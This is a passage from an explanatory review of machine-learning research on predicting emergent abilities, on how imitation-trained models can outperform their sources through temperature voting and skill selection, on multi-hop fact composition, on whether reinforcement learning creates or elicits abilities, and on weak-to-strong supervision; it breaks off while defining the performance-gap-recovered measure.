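### Predicting an ability and finding its source

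The dispute is mostly about whether these jumps can be predicted, and the evidence supports a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics and inside the network. Forecasting is still not routine, even with better metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple curves in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them when models differ in their data and training methods.

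One way to predict sudden abilities is to train a small model directly on the task and see whether the ability appears early. Berti and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) could do this, but only for models up to about four times larger. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when an ability will appear in an individual training run, but it has not established that this works for the most advanced models. The method needs a warning sign inside the network that appears before the ability does, and for most abilities of concern nobody knows what to look for. Leading developers also train each model only once, so they have no failed runs for comparison.

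Even a perfect forecast would not show where an ability comes from. A model could improve smoothly or suddenly, whether it is memorising more answers or learning a general method. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that focusing on metrics, loss thresholds and prompts misses the underlying question. He thinks abilities arise from the joint behaviour of many simple, nonlinear units, as in other complex systems. This may be right, but it applies to everything a neural network does, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular answer was memorised or worked out.

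In another study that Berti and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the answers of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters followed the frequency of related phrases in their training text. On trivia questions, the link grew stronger in larger models, which suggests that they were remembering more, but on school mathematics problems it grew weaker. A scaling curve would not have shown this difference, which Wang and colleagues could measure only because they could search the models' training text.

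## How a model that imitates people can outperform each of them

Transcendence occurs when a model scores higher than the best of the sources whose data it learned to imitate. Zhang and colleagues studied it with chess models, and Abreu and colleagues studied it with invented facts.

### Why exact imitation falls short

Suppose $k$ sources supplied the data. On a question $x$, source $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, and each answer earns a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write $R(f)$ for the average score of $f$ over a whole test. A trained model $\hat f$ transcends its sources if

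$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This standard compares the model with whichever source does best on the test as a whole. A model that answers legal questions like a lawyer and medical questions like a doctor transcends both on a test that mixes the two, although neither would learn anything from it in their own field. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) also considers the harder standard of beating whoever is best on each question.

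Zhang and colleagues first show that a perfect imitator cannot transcend at all. They assume unlimited data, and that each source is equally likely to have answered each question. The model that best predicts such data gives every answer its average probability across the sources:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model then picks its answers at random with these probabilities, its score is the average of the sources' scores. If three sources score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the best source does at least as well as the model. A chess model of this kind finds good moves, and makes blunders, as often as the players it imitates do on average.

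### How a lower temperature acts as a vote

The model can do better if it picks its answers differently, even though it has learned nothing more. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its more probable answers. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

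A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and a lower one shifts probability towards the answers that were already likely.

Suppose ten players each find the right move in 40% of positions. In one position, four play the right move and the other six each play a different wrong one. A model that imitates them gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each wrong move 0.1. At temperature 1, it is right 40% of the time, like the players. At 0.5, the right move has a probability of $0.16/(0.16 + 6 \times 0.01) \approx 0.73$, and at 0.25 it has about 0.98. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted. The right move doesn't need a majority, as long as every wrong move is less common.

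In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues apply temperature using $e^{q/\tau}$ instead of $p^{1/T}$, where $q$ is the probability itself. With that formula, a temperature of 1 would turn the 0.4 above into 0.18, so temperatures under the two formulas are not interchangeable. The proofs rely only on what happens as the temperature approaches zero, when both formulas push the probability of the most probable answer toward 1. In their experiments, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, as usual.

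A vote can improve on a player even when all the training data comes from that player. If the player knows the right moves but slips at random in 30% of positions, the slips scatter over many wrong moves, so the most common choice in each kind of position is still the right one. This corrects only random slips, so if the player always answers a certain threat badly, the model will learn the bad answer.

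### Chess models that outplay their players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500 (higher ratings mean stronger players). The models read each game as a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

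At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above everyone they had imitated. They did so only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model did not exceed its sources.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. It also raised how often the model found the best move from 23% to 30%. Gains concentrated in a few positions make sense if weak players mostly play reasonably but lose games through a single serious blunder. When different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of the blunders.

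This works only if the players make different errors. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but otherwise one always attacks too early and the other always retreats. Lowering the temperature on a model of either player alone would make it worse, because each player's most common move is a mistake. But a model of both gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.3, so lowering its temperature makes it choose the right move more often than either player does.

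Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data had too little of this variety. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied least in the data with the 1500 limit and most in the data with the 1000 limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. All three were the same size and played without a board, so 1500 may have been close to the highest rating such a model can reach. Training a larger model on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

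### Removing errors in an invented world

Abreu and colleagues call this first route to transcendence "skill denoising", and they tested it on facts instead of moves. They invented a world with the structure of a real database and about 25,000 people, places and other entries, linked by some 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Each simulated source contained a mixture of true facts and random errors, and generated short paragraphs about the entries. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete the facts.

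With 100 sources who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it stayed close to its sources' 20%. The large gain was possible because, on a typical fact, about 20 sources agree on the truth, while the other 80 name many different wrong people or places. The experiment shows that a model can give the right answer when most of its sources are wrong, provided that they rarely make the same error.

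### Learning from whoever knows the subject

People often make the same error, especially about subjects they don't know well. A model can still outperform them if those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. The proof that an exact imitator can't outperform its best source depends on every source being equally likely to have answered every question, so it doesn't apply here.

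For two sources, $a$ and $b$, they prove that a model of this kind can transcend only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well source $a$ does on question $x$, $g_a(x)$ is the share of the training text on that question that $a$ wrote, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test. In other words, sources who are better at a question must tend to write more about it.

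If a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ and beats them both, even at temperature 1. If they write equally about both fields, the model only matches them at 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, the model scores 42%.

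The condition is necessary but not sufficient. To transcend, the model has to beat both $a$ and $b$, but the proof adds its margins over the two, and that sum can be positive even when one margin is negative. Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields and the doctor is right 30% of the time in law and 80% in medicine, with the same shares of the text as before. The expression is still positive, at 0.15, but the model scores 80%, below the lawyer's 90%.

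In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each source more knowledge of some areas than others. They also varied how strictly the sources kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, when a fact came up, a source mentioned it 20% of the time if it knew nothing about the area and every time if it knew the area perfectly. With enough sources, the model was almost always right, even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and it did better when sources kept more strictly to what they knew. But the sources' errors still seem to have been random, so voting may have contributed, which makes the test weaker evidence that selection can overcome a misconception that many sources share.

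Cunningham had described the same mechanism two years earlier. A language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer, because those people write much of the text on their subjects. On subjects where the least accurate people write the most, such as conspiracy theories, this selection would make a model less accurate than the average person.

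Sometimes a user can choose the source directly. Maia-2, a chess model, takes a player's rating as an input and predicts what someone at that level would play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one. Its knowledge of chess was still present at the low setting. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and this accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

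This shows that a model can imitate weak players while still representing much of what stronger play requires, so its ordinary output can understate its ability. It isn't transcendence, though, because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and the new output layer learned to copy Maia-2's own choices at the highest setting.

### Answering questions that no source could answer

Skill generalization, the third route, must produce an answer that no single source could give, whereas denoising and selection return one that at least one source already gave. Abreu and colleagues tested it with two-hop questions, which require linking two facts, such as who wrote a film and which award that writer won. In their questions, each fact came from a different source.

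The researchers used a larger model for this, with 1 billion parameters, and gave it single facts along with up to 80,000 two-hop examples. In every example, unlike in the test questions, one source knew both facts. The model knew nearly all of the single facts, but it could often not combine them:

| Training or answering method | Correct answers across sources |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
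| All 80,000 two-hop examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate answer first | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples. Varied phrasing helped a little for the single facts and not at all for the two-hop examples.

Abreu and colleagues use simplicity to explain why the model needs so many examples. They calculate that linking facts is simpler than memorising answers once the number of two-hop examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the complexity of the linking method. Their data had about 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so linking should have been simpler unless that fixed amount was large. Yet the model answered only 34% of the questions correctly. A preference for simple solutions may be part of the explanation, but training doesn't reliably find the simple solution.

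More recent work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggests why. They trained a small model on invented facts, and it could answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had already served as the second step in some training example. The early layers correctly identified the linking person or thing, but the later layers had never learned to look up a fact from an intermediate answer. The second fact had mostly appeared in training as a question on its own, where the early layers retrieved the answer and the later ones only had to output it. When the researchers made the early and late layers share parameters and ran the network twice, it did much better.

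In the film example, the model would need both to know the writer's award and to have practice at going from the writer to the award in the middle of a longer question. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar limit. When no training example had used the linking person or thing in a two-hop question, standard models that learned to predict every token answered almost none of the test questions. A design that fed the intermediate answer back into the network could answer nearly all of them, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. With ordinary text prediction, its accuracy rose and then fell.

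Ordinary pre-training at a larger scale has not removed the difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The test used birth years that the models could find only through another person. Every model recalled a birth year directly at least 99% of the time, but on the two-step version only the largest models reached about 50%, and most others stayed near random guessing.

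Leading models do better with facts they learned in pre-training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored less than 5%. Gemini's 60% was with meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question, and it got 46% without the filler. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that the model did some hidden reasoning.

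How well a model combines facts seems to depend on the kind of fact as well as the size of the model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed if one was real. A real fact probably appears in many contexts on the web, which may give a model practice in using it that it doesn't get with an invented fact. So tests with invented facts may underestimate how well a large model combines what it learned in pre-training.

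Writing out the intermediate answer avoids much of the problem. The model first names the film's writer, which one source knew, and then the writer's award, which another source knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into two rounds of selection. No single source could have given the final answer, and people can read the intermediate step.

### When the sources share a misconception

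Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only if its most probable answer is right. The table below compares two positions in which players find the right move 40% of the time. In the first, their errors are spread over six moves, as before. In the second, half of all players make the same mistake and another 10% make a different mistake.

| Temperature | Probability of the right move, scattered errors | Probability of the right move, shared error |
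|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | 0.10 |

The players are equally good in both positions, but their vote is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other.

This also happens when researchers poll AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed many correct answers that some model had given.

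More voters help less than one might expect. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how many independent voters would give as stable a vote share as $n$ voters whose errors have a correlation of $\gamma$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1 between voters, a thousand of them count for about as much as ten independent ones. When each question has two options, a large enough group still reaches the right answer despite this correlation, provided the typical voter is more likely than not to be right on every one. Errors persist on questions where the typical voter is more likely to be wrong, and adding voters then makes a wrong result more certain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 language models, likewise finds that shared errors remain even in large committees.

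This is also hard to notice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that all voters agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect such a case. For the same reason, a model's confidence in an answer can't reveal a misconception that nearly all of its sources hold. This matters when developers use a majority vote as a training reward.

### How far the small experiments apply to large models

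The arithmetic applies to a model of any size, but the conditions are harder to meet on the web. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that every source answers every question, which isn't true even in chess, where most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data. A chess model therefore has to treat similar positions as the same. The 50-million-parameter models grouped positions internally by which side was winning, which is some evidence that they do this.

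Voting is harder in ordinary language than in chess, where each move has one standard notation. People can phrase the same answer in many ways, and temperature acts on tokens rather than meanings. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer in four equally common phrasings, while the other 40% all give the same wrong answer in the same words. Each right phrasing has a probability of 0.15 and the wrong one has 0.40, so the most probable text is wrong. Popular mistakes also get copied across the web, so some people's answers are counted many times.

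In the chess study, Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that the models answered better at lower temperatures. This suggests that removing noise helps in language too. The result doesn't establish transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

Selection probably carries over best, because specialists write much of the text on their subjects. It is a good explanation for why one chatbot can discuss both tax law and kidney disease better than almost anyone could. Combining facts also carries over, but unevenly, because the results depend heavily on the facts involved and on whether the model may write out its steps.

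These explanations do little to explain how a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, and Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes don't include the discovery of new skills. Cunningham suggests two further ways a model that imitates people might surpass them. One is by noticing a pattern in the data that people missed. A model that had read many astronomical records might predict where an observer would see Venus more accurately than it would answer a direct question about where Venus would be, because it would answer the question as a person would. Cunningham knew of no clear example of this in a language model.

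People can also often recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves. A model trained on their judgements instead of their attempts can use that extra knowledge. Cunningham cites a study in which people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to the human writers, who don't seem to have been explicitly aiming to meet the raters' criteria. But a model trained this way is no longer trained to imitate anyone, so the average skill of its sources doesn't limit it in the same way.

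## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, also lets a model learn without imitating people. But training can only reinforce solutions that the model writes itself, so the model must already have some chance of producing them.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones, and a higher score could come from either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes behaviour within the model's reach more reliable, and "creation" for training that extends that reach.

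### What pass@k measures

To tell the two apart, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k with a large $k$ indicates whether the model can solve a problem at all.

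Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model does almost twice as well as the untrained model when each gets one attempt. The untrained model is slightly ahead with four attempts and solves nearly all the problems with 128, while the trained model never solves more than half.

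### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

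On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost none that its base model could not. The base model could have guessed some answers correctly, since the checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked from a set of school problems. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

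A problem that the model never solves cannot teach it anything under the usual method, GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards (in practice, the program adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer fails or every answer succeeds, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the problem has no effect.

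Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure as $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem and $G$ is the group size. With groups of eight, the 50% problem in the example above produces a signal 99% of the time and the 2% problem only 15% of the time. Most of the updates therefore come from the 50% problem. They can also make the model worse at the 2% problem, because the same parameters handle both. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes the fall in pass@k to this kind of interference, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solved.

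Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them, but training a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues did not settle whether a model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer would overtake its base model. That question affects whether their result applies to leading models, which are larger than the ones they studied.

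### Multiplying the chances of each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training can create an ability without teaching the model any new steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, a little over twice what it was, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, about 70 times what it was.

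To test this, the researchers used four invented systems of calculation that could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each expression is a move along a line. "Forward ad" is 3 places forward and "back ef" is 33 places back, so together they make "back ec", which is 30 places back. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

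Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, averaging 60% success on this group. The success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts a researcher samples. At a success rate of 0.0024, the chance of at least one success is about 27% in 128 attempts and about 92% in 1,024, so a researcher would usually call the ability new after 128 attempts but old after 1,024.

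Wang and colleagues count a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, because 128 failures in a row are strong evidence that the rate is lower than that. The problem in the earlier example, with a 2% success rate, falls below this threshold. But the base model would solve that problem at least once in 128 attempts 92% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would count it as solvable by the base model.

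The two groups therefore disagree more about what to call the effect of training than about what training does. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning amplified skills the models already had. The change is still large for a user, because the average number of attempts needed for one success falls from about 410 to 6.

### A task family that went from 0% to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a case that is harder to attribute to too few attempts. They adapted Manufactoria, an old online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept any tape that contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

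Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, which is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve these puzzles than 128 failures on one puzzle would be.

Training that rewarded only complete solutions from the start produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. Performance improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with the model still almost never passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

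The number of attempts makes such a long plateau less mysterious. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, about half of the updates would contain a success to reinforce.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what anyone could practically draw from it beforehand. But partial credit also showed which failed programs were closer to working, which a plain pass or fail doesn't. The result depended on people designing a reward that the model could reach, and on a harder family of puzzles the model stayed at zero even with the same partial credit.

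Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were suitably related to the target family. Practising on puzzles about matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, but practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help much.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model can perform each step almost perfectly and still fail at every problem that combines the steps, so its success rate on a sequence is not always the product of its success rates on the steps. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 52817 becomes 28175 and then 58175. The models learned each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, but none of them solved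 any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

Reinforcement learning then left two of the three models at zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48% on average over three runs. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, so reinforcement learning had some correct solutions to reinforce. Qu also created such a starting point deliberately. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 6% right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%.

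Qu concludes that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates abilities unless we specify what the base model can already do. That seems right, and it also shows a gap in the multiplication argument, which has no term for choosing the next step or carrying a result into that step.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar gap in tasks such as editing a list. Training on single insertions and deletions barely helped models carry out a sequence of them. Training on whole sequences improved performance on sequences and generally maintained or improved it on single operations. Long sequences are harder partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets 99% of operations right completes 30 in a row only 74% of the time. Long sequences also produce intermediate lists unlike those in the single-step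 exercises. Wang and colleagues may have had better results because their problems had at most five operations and some of their models started out weak at the individual operations.

Reinforcement learning on whole problems can teach models to recombine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the trained models solved about 70% of puzzles with five numbers and a little over 40% of those with six.

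In a further test, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the form $A/B + C$, including longer versions of it. The trained model learned to use the form anyway. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as training used. So the model could already produce the form before training, and it learned when to use it.

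Some combinations stayed difficult, such as $A/(B - C/D)$, where the model has to write the first division before it has worked out what to divide by. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used this shape, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, used recombination to create training problems. As a model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems no longer provide a training signal. In one run, such problems grew to about 75% of the training set. Xu and colleagues made them useful again by chaining them together. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. The answer is 7. The combined problem defines $X$ as that sum and $Y$ as $X-6$, then uses $Y$ in place of the number 1 in a second problem. The model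 must solve the first problem to get the second right, and because $Y$ equals 1, the checker can still use the second problem's original answer.

Chained problems raised average accuracy on six tests from 28.1% to 31.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 29.2% to 39.7% for one with 30 billion. The larger gain may partly reflect a weak comparison, because the 30-billion model with ordinary training did worse than the 14-billion one. On one set of science questions, the 14-billion model did slightly worse with chained problems. All these scores are for single attempts, so they show that the method is useful but not whether it adds abilities.

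### Skills lost during training

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, show that a rising average can hide large losses. For each problem, they recorded the best success rate that the model had reached so far, and split the overall change in accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}$$

Attained gain is how far the best rate exceeds the starting rate, and unrecovered loss is how far the current rate has fallen below the best. When trained on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7.

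The set of training problems was fixed, so new material did not cause the loss. But the problems that produce a training signal change as the model improves, and so do the solutions that training reinforces. To isolate the effect of these changes, Shen and colleagues collected successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the models to imitate them, some in the original order and others in shuffled order. In all six comparisons, the original order caused more forgetting. For a Llama model learning to program, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

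A simple remedy is to keep mixing earlier successful solutions into the training. This cut the loss for Qwen3-8B from 17.5 points to 4.5. The attained gain was also smaller, at 22.1 points, but final accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 34.4% without the remedy. The difference was greater on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, where a smaller Qwen model reached 58.6% with the remedy and 31.8% without it. In the ordinary run, the model forgot how to solve some puzzles and stopped producing correct answers to them, so it had none to relearn from.

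Some of what looks like a limit on reinforcement learning is therefore forgetting, which developers can reduce. Shen and colleagues also found that the effect of ordinary training varied by task. On logic and letter puzzles, it raised both pass@1 and pass@64. On mathematics and programming, it raised pass@1 but lowered the share of problems solved in many attempts below the base model's.

Forgetting also affects models that carry out long programming tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retested a model on tasks it had not trained on for at least 150 updates and found that its average reward had dropped by about ten points. Developers who watched only the tasks still in training would have missed this. Part of the drop came from badly formatted or cut-off answers, which rose from 0.25% to 2.3% of attempts on one set of tasks. Each of those scores −1, so they would account for roughly four of the ten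 points if the attempts would otherwise have earned the average reward. The model may still have been able to fix the bugs in those cases.

### How much came from a teacher's solutions

Cai and colleagues report some of the broadest gains in pass@256, but their method also trains the model on solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the student learned to imitate them, then trained with reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems.

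They applied this to five models and tested them on two years of AIME problems and 500 other mathematics problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. But the total unsolved fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed to solve 38 that their base models had solved.

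Ordinary training averaged −0.5, but its effects varied widely. It lowered one Llama score by 18 points and raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% that the curriculum achieved. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

Cai and colleagues argue that the teacher's solutions only bring hard problems within reach, and that reinforcement learning then makes the new reasoning reliable. Qu's experiment makes this plausible, since a few hundred examples or fewer were enough to start the process there. But Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model extends what a student can solve. Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unclear how much of the 9.8 points came from reinforcement learning.

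The teacher's examples may also have taught the models to finish their answers and mark them clearly, which is simpler than learning new mathematics. The examples all followed a set structure, with a check midway and a clearly marked final answer. One of the five base models had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, yet it got only 15% of the 500 mathematics problems right on its first attempt. A score that low suggests that some attempts may have failed because the model did not finish or mark its answer properly, which a few dozen well-structured examples could help to correct. Running the same curriculum without the teacher, and separately training on the teacher's examples without reinforcement learning, would distinguish between these explanations.

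## Training strong models on weaker or easier supervision

A model can learn a lot from a teacher that solves problems it can't, but the developers of the most capable models have no such teacher and have to rely on people or weaker models. They could train a strong model on all of a weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and hope it learns the task rather than the mistakes. Or they could train it only on problems easy enough for the supervisor to label correctly, and hope it can then solve harder ones.

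### The weak-to-strong procedure

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this with existing models, they put a small model in the place of the person and a large one in the place of the more capable model. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new examples.
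2. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the "ceiling", or how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student ends up better than its supervisor. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

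$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is $15/20 = 0.75$. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. PGR does not reflect the size of the gap, though. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 61.5% also has a PGR of 0.75.

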